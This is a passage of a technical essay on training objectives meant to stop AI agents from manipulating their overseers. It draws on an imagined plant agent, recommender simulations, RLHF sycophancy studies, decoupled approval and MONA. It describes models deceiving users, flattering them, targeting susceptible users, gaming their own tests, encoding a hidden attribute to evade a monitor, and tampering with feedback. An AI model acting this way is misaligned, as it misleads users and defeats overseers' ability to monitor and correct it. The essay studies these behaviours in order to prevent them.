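Some of the variables that matter most may be hidden. In the earlier example, the board's chair also runs the night shift, so the chair's understanding of the plant affects both output and the limit. That understanding is a recanting witness, and nobody can observe it directly.

Proximal inference corrects for a hidden variable by using two proxies for it. The analyst looks for a function of the first proxy, called a bridge function, whose average equals the average outcome at every value of the second. If the proxies meet certain conditions, the two averages are also equal at every value of the hidden variable.

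*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for hidden common causes to study whether prenatal care reduces premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Smoking is the witness, and the data don't include mothers' exposure to violence and racism, which may affect every other variable.

Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, deal with a hidden witness. In simulations with 1,000 observations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 92% to 93% of the time. When they treated proxies for the witness as if they were the witness itself, coverage fell to between 21% and 34%.

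They then applied the method to an American survey that followed people from high school into adult work, with self-discipline and similar traits as the hidden witness. One set of proxies was lateness, absence and homework time, and the other was suspensions, fights and arrests. They estimated that the test-score gains from a college-preparatory track raised later wages by $3.18 an hour for students on that track, but that the same kind of gain would lower them by $3.47 an hour for students otherwise on the general track. Unlike in the simulations, there is no known true value to compare these estimates with.

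Both methods estimate a different effect from the one the path-specific objective requires. They hold the witness at a single value throughout and remove only the direct arrow from the action to the mediator. At the plant, the board would receive the default report but see the machines as they really ran. An agent trained on the resulting score would gain nothing by slanting a report, but could still gain by running the machines in a way that impressed the board.

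The conditions would also be demanding for human overseers. The two proxies for the chair's understanding might be the chair's questions about the agent's report and the chair's results on a quiz set by an outside trainer. The report may affect the questions directly, but it must affect the quiz results only through the chair's understanding. That is plausible if the trainer never sees the report and the agent never sees the quiz. Each proxy must also be detailed enough to distinguish the relevant levels of understanding, so a pass-or-fail quiz won't work if there are five.

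Finally, every kind of report must have some chance of occurring in every situation, so the designers would have to let the agent send misleading reports at random. They might do this in a trial with volunteers and an imaginary plant, but they could hardly do it with a real board, and the volunteers' responses might differ from the board's.

### The game that sells weapons

Estimation can fail for reasons other than a recanting witness. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman showed this in 2021 with a counterexample to an earlier design for an agent that chooses posts based on what a user would click if the user's opinions had not changed.

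In one example, an AI system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, and its objective is to make the players spend money. It can match a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys it. The designers want to remove the incentive to change how players rank the weapons, so they score each match as if the player still had the original ranking.

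First suppose the choice is between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful in a fight, and only the player's ranking of the swords differs. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashier sword.

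If an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who loses to a mace ranks maces higher and also learns how to use one, so ranking and knowledge now change together.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace raised | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed |

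The designers' score depends on the last row. In one model that fits all the data, the ranking determines the purchase, so the prediction for that row is a longsword. In another, knowledge determines the purchase, and the prediction is the mace. Under the second model, restoring the original ranking changes nothing, so the system keeps matching players with mace-wielding opponents, as it would without the safeguard.

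Real data would probably contain a few cases like the last row, but they could mislead the system too. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system might then treat every player as if they were that artist.

### What the replies settle

Everitt accepted the example as a good critique and agreed that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the agent's utility are statistically related. He and his co-authors adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" partly to distinguish such an incentive from influence as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

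Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs for agents that act repeatedly, objected to the example's diagram. He added an arrow from knowledge to ranking. He also added a direct path from the choice of opponent to purchases, since an opponent who stole the player's possessions would force the player to buy replacements. The designers can then hold both knowledge and ranking at their original values, which avoids some of the strange combinations. But each variable they hold fixed leaves the system less able to raise purchases, and Holtman observed that if they fixed enough of them, they might as well choose opponents at random.

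Everitt's reply defends the theorem, which describes an agent scored with the correct causal model. If the ranking does determine purchases, a correct model predicts a longsword in the last row and the incentive disappears. The objection still holds against an agent scored with a model learned from data. Such a model can use an unprotected variable as a stand-in for the protected one, which restores the reward for manipulation. This is worse than the errors of a recanting twin, because those errors don't restore the incentive.

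Holtman's remedy works if the designers can protect everything that changes along with the delicate variable without making the agent much less useful. Suppose a slanted report makes the plant's board more trusting and also teaches it to judge the plant by the most flattering measures. If only trust is delicate, a learned model may represent the relaxed limit as an effect of what the board learned. The designers can make the board's knowledge delicate too, and the agent loses little usefulness if the board only sets limits. It loses much more when the chair also runs the night shift, because the agent would then gain nothing by telling the chair about a faulty valve.

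The other remedy is to collect data in which the two variables don't change together. Outside inspectors could teach some boards about the measures without any report from the agent. If those boards kept the old limit, the engineers would have evidence that trust, rather than knowledge, was responsible.

### Reading the overseers' minds

All these methods need some record of what overseers believe. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the practical obstacles, because designers must observe at least part of the delicate state and beliefs are hard to observe. Designers can see only what overseers say and do, which the agent can also affect.

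Suppose the engineers treat questions from the board as a sign that it is worried, and silence as a sign that it isn't. Half of all boards are worried. After a plain report, a worried board asks questions with probability 0.8 and an unworried one with probability 0.2. If the board asks nothing, the chance that it is worried is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

Now the agent sends a long report that answers the obvious questions in advance without making anyone less worried. A worried board now asks questions with probability only 0.4, while an unworried one still asks with probability 0.2. If the board is silent, the chance that it is worried is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. Engineers who still used the old probabilities would put it at 20%.

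The mistake carries over into the next decision, because the path-specific objective restarts its baseline from the overseers' current state. The simulated board would be calmer than the real one, and the agent would plan for a higher limit than it was likely to get. The agent could also gain if its score for one action included that action's effect on later measurements. The designers should therefore treat both the board's beliefs and the record of them as delicate.

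That removes the incentive to distort the record but doesn't make the record accurate. For accuracy, the designers need a source of evidence which the agent's messages can affect only by changing what the overseers believe. For example, an outside interviewer who has not read the agent's reports could question the board members separately, using questions the agent has not seen.

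## Influence that remains without an incentive

Even if the engineers solve the estimation problem, so that the plant agent gains nothing by changing the board's mind, the agent may still change it. The agent with the quick reporting template, for example, slanted its report only to save time, but it still misled the board. How well a path-specific objective protects overseers therefore depends on how often agents mislead people by accident while doing useful work.

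### Means and side effects

Whether an effect is a means or a side effect depends on why the agent chose its action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test, under which an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payment, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of Alice's car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

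The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π].

Y is a set of variables, and the agent intends their outcomes only if no smaller set satisfies the inequality. An agent can therefore act for several reasons at once. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax may intend all three, but doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

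With the quick template, the slanted report brings 62 units today and the plain one 60. The table shows what the plain report would be worth if it were guaranteed to reproduce some of the slanted report's effects.

| Effects that the plain report reproduces | Agent scored on total output | Path-specific agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 124 |
| The board's response | 152 | 124 |
| Today's output | 126 | 126 |
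| Both | 154 | 126 |
| *Score of the slanted report* | *154* | *126* |

The agent scored on total output would score as well with the plain report as with the slanted one only if the plain report also produced both the 2 extra units today and the change in the board's opinion, so it intends both effects. The path-specific agent would need only the 2 extra units, so it intends those, and the board's changed opinion is a side effect.

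Lawyers would call this kind of intention direct. Indirect intent, a broader legal concept, also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. If slanted reports nearly always led the board to relax the limit, the path-specific agent could indirectly intend that result without directly intending it.

Ward and colleagues prove that their concept of intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, in which a path must run from the decision through the outcome to utility. They also propose inferring intentions from behaviour by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent then acts differently. One game-playing agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the far right, so reaching the coin had not been a sufficient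 reason for its behaviour. The plant's engineers could likewise have a court fix the limit and check whether the agent still slants its reports.

The behavioural test can mislead if fixing the outcome changes something else. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making explosives, but refused when the user added that they already knew how. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, although a naive reading of the refusal would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

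### A test that includes side effects

A board that has been misled by accident needs a concept that ignores the agent's reasons. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive by comparing an agent with a baseline policy π₀. The designers choose a measure of distance, δ, and a threshold, c. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if, for every optimal policy π, some setting ε of the random inputs gives

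δ(W under π, W under π₀) > c.

An agent has an impact incentive when every optimal policy moves W further than the threshold from its baseline value. With the quick template, slanting is the only optimal policy. It changes the board's decision whenever the board's random number falls between 0.1 and 0.8, so there is an impact incentive relative to the plain report.

The graphical test requires both the variable and some utility node to lie downstream of the decision. No policy could change a variable that the decision can't affect, and if the decision couldn't affect utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline. The test doesn't require a path from the variable to utility. The length of the board's minutes therefore passes, though it failed the test for a control incentive because it doesn't affect output.

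To apply the test to a path-specific agent, the designers should draw the real board and the simulated board as separate variables. The report affects the real board's opinion and also affects the score through today's output. Of the two boards' opinions, only the simulated one affects the score. The real opinion therefore allows an impact incentive but no control incentive.

This test is much easier to pass than the one for control incentives. Almost everything the agent affects will pass, so a pass shows only that an impact incentive is possible. For example, before the plant had its template, slanting carried a penalty of 5 units, and the best policy was the same as the baseline, so there was no impact. To rule out an impact incentive on the board from the diagram alone, the designers would have to stop the agent from affecting the board at all, which would also stop it from reporting.

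The broader concept is still useful because the line between means and side effects can depend on how an analyst draws the diagram. Carey describes a system that learns to predict the reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest prediction. For the same machine, the future state of the world is a means if the analyst treats real reward as the utility, but a side effect if the analyst treats the prediction as the utility. The future state passes the impact test in both diagrams. Side effects can also be systematic when an unprotected variable stands in for a protected one, as Carey and colleagues warned and the game that sells weapons illustrates.

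### Recommendations that change their readers

Farquhar and colleagues measured the influence left over in a simulation of news recommendation, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a recommender (a small neural network) chooses a type of article for a user and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users who click become more loyal, so they return more often. All users become more interested in the type of article they have just seen.

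The experiment used 20 copies of this world and a population of recommenders. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This creates the incentive, because a recommender that has made its users more predictable scores well and gets copied.

The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy. They calculated it as if users' interests had followed one of three baselines:

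- **Fixed state:** the interests users had at the start
- **Forecast:** a rule by which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular at every step
- **Policy:** the interests users would have developed under random recommendations

Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same. Loyalty, which the researchers had left unprotected, changed as much as before. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

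But users' interests kept drifting even when the recommendations were random, because seeing any article makes a user want more like it. They drifted faster when users saw the same topic repeatedly, as happens when a recommender is accurate. In this world, a system that serves people's existing tastes well also changes those tastes, whatever its incentives.

We can't infer much about real readers from the amount of drift that remained, because Farquhar and colleagues chose how strongly each article affects its reader. They also couldn't say how much drift would have been acceptable. They point out that they had no ideal score to compare with, because designers don't really know how users' preferences ought to develop.

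### Why moving the recommenders around did not help

Krueger and colleagues had already tried another remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the world at every step, so a learner that influences its users leaves them before it can benefit from that influence.

One experiment tested the idea on a simple game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. A learner rewarded only for the present step should never cooperate, and under ordinary training learners almost always learned not to. With population-based training, many learners did cooperate, because those that had recently cooperated scored better and were more likely to be copied. Context swapping moved learners between copies of the game, so the later reward went to a rival, the next learner to arrive in that copy. Cooperation then fell almost to its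 level under ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in some small populations.

At the plant, the equivalent would be to send each agent to a different plant overnight. An agent that slanted today's report would lose 5 units, and its successor would gain the 28 units from the board's response.

In the news simulation, however, context swapping did not work well. Farquhar and colleagues found that it slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. But swapping users also kept the recommenders from fitting any one group too closely, so they eventually became more accurate, which caused more drift.

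Context swapping also weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced. The copies diverge over time, so a learner may face users with a very different history from those it left. A path-specific baseline avoids this by restarting from the real state before each decision.

### Is human judgement stable enough?

The remaining influence is acceptable only if human judgement is stable, meaning that actions with other aims are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues, who suggested that political beliefs might be stable, also describe how this could fail. The articles a user finds most interesting might be the ones that would radicalise them, so a recommender could radicalise people just by interesting them. Farquhar and colleagues leave the study of such "incentivized side-effects" to future work.

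Conversations with AI systems can shift people's views, which is a good reason to remove the incentive for deliberate influence. But testing a system that is meant to persuade doesn't show how an AI system affects people's judgement while it pursues a different goal.

A more relevant test would compare a slight slant with open persuasion. Suppose a chatbot that covertly slants its answers moved opinion by 1 percentage point over several weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 20.

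The smaller figure would be mildly reassuring, because a side effect might well look like a slight slant spread over weeks of ordinary use. But a slanted report to a review board is covert like the slanted answers and concentrated like the open conversation, so neither figure would be a reliable estimate of its effect.

Professional overseers also differ from the public in ways that make them harder to influence in some respects and easier in others. They know their subject, can send inspectors and have to justify their decisions to one another. But people hear about political questions from many sources, while the plant's board may know the condition of a tank only from the agent, and expertise offers the board little protection when it is missing a fact.

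Even a small shift can matter more on a board than in a survey, because a majority vote can magnify an influence that all the members share. Suppose nine members decide by majority vote, and each independently has a 50% chance of voting to relax the limit. If a report raises each member's chance by 1 percentage point, the chance that the board relaxes the limit rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If it raises each by 20 points, the board's chance rises to about 90%. The example is simplified, since real members talk to each other and a point of opinion in a survey isn't a point of voting probability.

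Board members may also serve for years, and the path-specific baseline restarts from the board's current state, which includes any side effects of earlier reports. A trial with working professionals would be more informative than a survey of the public. The engineers could present the same readings to several panels, to some in a plain report and to others in the form the path-specific agent selects, and compare the limits the panels set over several months.

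### Limiting the influence itself

If overseers prove easy to mislead by accident, designers can limit the agent's influence on them, intended or not. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue for this partly because systems that cannot reason about manipulating users can still influence them in systematically undesirable ways.

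Their method starts with records of how people responded to earlier recommenders. A model trained on these records predicts how people's preferences would change under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it. The new recommender then trains on the sum of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ*).

Each r measures the value of the items people choose according to a different set of preferences: those they have at the time (uₜ), those they started with (u₀), and those they would have developed under random recommendations (uₜ*). The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two count. A recommender that leads people to like what they used to dislike scores higher on the first term and lower on the others.

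The researchers tested this on simulated users, with equal weights and a recommender trained to plan ahead.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement (the first row) by about 30%. The large rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained on that sum. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting people's preferences, which may not be true in other settings.

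Those results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged recommenders with a learned model instead, the penalised one still scored higher. But the model's estimate of the unpenalised recommender's total was 7.17, and the true figure was 3.36. Designers could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but they might wrongly conclude from it that a harmful one was safe enough.

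The method also penalises harmless changes. Nobody can list every acceptable way for preferences to develop, so a recommender may lose points for helping people discover a new interest. A stricter constraint, that people must develop exactly as they would have without the system, often allows only inaction.

Carey suggests the choice between the two approaches should depend on what designers want to prevent. If they know how a variable ought to behave, they can penalise any departure from that behaviour. For example, a platform might want its recommender to counteract political extremism, even when other people's posts cause it. If designers object only to manipulation and don't mind people changing their minds in other ways, a path-specific objective is more suitable. The plant's board is closer to the second case, since nobody can specify in advance what it should think.

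One practical advantage of penalties, Carey notes, is that designers can compare how often each outcome occurs under two policies, which ordinary experiments can reveal. They don't need to know what the same board would have done under both. At the plant, they would compare a 0.8 chance of a relaxed limit with a 0.1 chance. However, this comparison misses any influence that leaves the frequencies unchanged. If a report led the board to relax the limit on dangerous days instead of safe ones, but no more often, the penalty would be zero.

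The plant's engineers could also combine the approaches by subtracting λ times the change in the probability of a relaxed limit, compared with the plain report. Slanting changes this probability by 0.7. With the quick template, an agent scored on total output gains 154 − 124 = 30 units by slanting, so λ must exceed 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43, to deter it. The path-specific agent gains only 126 − 124 = 2 units, so a λ of 3 is enough. A λ this small is enough because the template saves so little. If it saved 20 units, λ would have to be about 29.

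A lighter penalty also does less harm if the engineers choose a poor baseline. In the case of the cracked tank, an honest report changed the chance of a relaxed limit by 0.4 compared with silence. If silence were the baseline, the agent would be penalized about 17 units for honesty with a λ of 43, but only 1.2 with a λ of 3. A lower λ also gives the agent less incentive to hold the board near the baseline. With a λ of 3, that incentive is never worth more than 3 units, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

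## Approximations used in training

Nobody can yet reliably predict how real overseers would respond under a baseline, and as far as public documents show, no frontier laboratory trains its models with an explicit path-specific objective. But researchers have found changes to ordinary training that weaken the path through overseers and do not require a causal model.

These changes matter most for language models, which learn partly from human ratings. A person who rates answers is an overseer in a small way, because the ratings affect how the model will behave next. The model can get a higher rating by giving a better answer or by giving one that makes the person rate more generously.

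### What models learn from ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

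| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistant with a faulty booking tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
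| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds despite earlier safety training. It did not need to plan far ahead because each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible, while the rest gave bad ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A tester who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have missed this. The model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

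Two remedies worked poorly. Safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model discard harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

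Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings but not how often it would learn this from real users. A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly wrong, but automated evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear from this case how much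 the ratings contributed.

Later work found the same tension in larger samples. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A preference model predicts which answers people prefer and supplies the reward in training. One trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer.

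Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered five kinds of harmful content, two models and two training methods. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Most rates of harmful content stayed low. The gains in persuasiveness also held with real people, who preferred one trained model's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 choices.

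### Why training amplifies a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference for agreement among raters grows during training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward r to people's ratings. It then makes high-reward answers more likely while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. A number β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

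Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. Under ideal training, that probability changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that agree, m₀ is its average over answers that don't, and Z is its average over all answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever m₁ exceeds m₀.

For example, suppose β is 1, agreeing answers earn a reward of 1, and corrections earn 0. A model that agreed half the time would then agree about 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time. A model that is already sure of the facts therefore changes little.

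Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. But like other penalties, this one works only against bad influence that designers can already define.

The raters may also get worse. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents for long periods lose some of the skill and attention that supervision requires. If developers train new models on those people's feedback, the loss can affect the new models too. The paper describes this feedback loop as a possibility and does not measure it.

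### How far ahead training looks

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training scores an action. Shortening it is the simplest way to weaken the path through overseers. For example, an agent at the plant sends the plain report if it is scored only on today's output.

Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon matters. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent can't learn a ten-step manipulation from five-step episodes. It also gives the agent more time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing someone. But it can also expose the harm. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead would account for the later loss of trust.

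A further proof covers a simple model in which a person can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could earn without it, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change. There is no similar guarantee that a short horizon removes every incentive.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the updated model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but by Carroll and colleagues' argument, it could also reward a model for slowly making its users easier to satisfy.

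Experiments have not established how large this effect is in language models. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps, but their training was unstable at that length. The real horizon can also be longer than designers intend. For example, population-based training rewarded learners for effects beyond the present step.

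An agent with a one-step horizon neglects much useful work because the benefits come later. The plant agent would never order the upgrade that loses 10 units today to gain 30 tomorrow. Decoupled approval and MONA both keep the short horizon and rely on an overseer to judge the later effects of actions.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) considers an overseer who scores each action by how desirable it is overall, including its later consequences. The agent can tamper with this score, for example by altering the device that records it or by changing the overseer's mood. In ordinary training, the tampering action itself receives the inflated score, so training reinforces that action.

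Decoupled approval separates the two:

1. The agent draws an action a from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, k, from the same policy and submits it as a proposal.
3. The overseer scores k.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to that score. It doesn't reinforce a.

Write π(k) for the probability that the policy chooses k, δ(k) for the overseer's true approval of k, and c(a) for the amount that carrying out a adds to the recorded score. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as training adjusts the policy. The average update is then proportional to

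E[(δ(k) + c(a)) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(k)].

The second term splits into a product because a and k are independent. Its last factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k)] = Σₖ π(k) ∇log π(k) = Σₖ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

Because the probabilities of all the proposals always add up to 1, the extra term averages to zero. Only the true approval is left, so tampering brings no gain on average. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, and the extra term becomes ∇E[c(a)], which pushes the agent towards more tampering.

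Suppose the plant's board would give a plain report 10 points and a slanted one 4. A slanted report puts the board in a generous mood, which adds 20 points to any score it gives that day.

| Report the agent sends | Score if it proposes a plain report | Score if it proposes a slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 4 |
| Slanted | 30 | 24 |

In ordinary training, a plain report scores 10 and a slanted one scores 24, so training favours slanting. If the agent slants half of its reports, plain proposals average 20 under decoupled training and slanted ones average 14. This 6-point lead is the same as it would be if the board's mood never changed.

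Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
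|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-horizon reward with one-step approval. Agents trained this way still moved blocks they happened to pass, and decoupling removed much of that. In the last row, agents disturbed blocks in about 6% of episodes even when they had nothing to gain. The detector failed because the agent learned to shift each block a little at a time.

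These results are averages of two training runs per method. The "overseer" was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was far more accurate than a person's would be. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of decoupled approval on language models.

The proof also assumes that tampering raises every proposal's score equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise the score only of proposals like itself. Suppose a slanted report persuades the board that slanted reports are helpful, adding 20 points to slanted proposals and nothing to plain ones. If the agent slants with probability p, slanted proposals average 4 + 20p points, compared with 10 for plain ones. Training discourages slanting while p is below 0.3 and encourages it above that. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method could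 still work if such actions are rare enough.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply one-step training to language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Sebastian Farquhar was also the first author of the original paper on path-specific objectives. At each step the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. A board that already intends to relax the limit can give the plant's upgrade 30 points of approval, so the agent orders it for a total of −10 + 30 = 20. A board that intends to keep the limit gives it nothing.

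Farquhar and colleagues aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several undesirable steps that work only in combination. They use the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to prove that a MONA agent can have such an incentive over the present state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinarily trained agent can have one over all of these.

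In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automated judge checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the code's success reinforce the choice of tests. Across ten training runs per method, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests than ordinarily trained models did, but higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

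The second experiment is closer to the plant's slanted report. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities, but the MONA model's did not, and the MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

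In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole under a camera. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The fully short-sighted agent did the task as intended, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without cheating.

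*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for neural-network agents, using data released with this experiment. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA fails if the approval itself depends on the outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulation in which a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished the task. The first model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

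The same would happen at the plant if engineers calculated approval from the limit the board sets overnight. Even accurate forecasts could cause trouble if used as approval. Someone asked only to predict total output would give 124 for the plain report and 147 for the slanted one, which would reward slanting before the result is known. Farquhar and colleagues raise this concern about prediction markets, whose traders may foresee that an action will earn a high reward without telling the overseer why. The approval has to reflect whether the overseer thinks the report is good.

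Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one is also difficult. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were mostly single runs of up to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

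With good approval, the main drawback is that the agent loses strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. For the systems of early 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring instead, and to keep MONA for much more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

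Developers also have to choose how much counts as one step. An agent can carry out an entire manipulation within a step that covers a whole day's work, but if each step is a single sentence, the overseer has to forecast the value of every sentence.

### Which paths the methods remove

Both methods remove all of an action's later effects from its score, then restore only those that the overseer foresees and approves of. They do not separate delicate from robust state.

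| Path from an action to its score | Path-specific objective | Decoupled approval | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the machinery to later output | Counted | Only as the overseer foresees it | Only as the overseer foresees it |
| Through the overseers to later limits | Removed | Removed, unless the overseer approves of it | Removed, unless the overseer approves of it |
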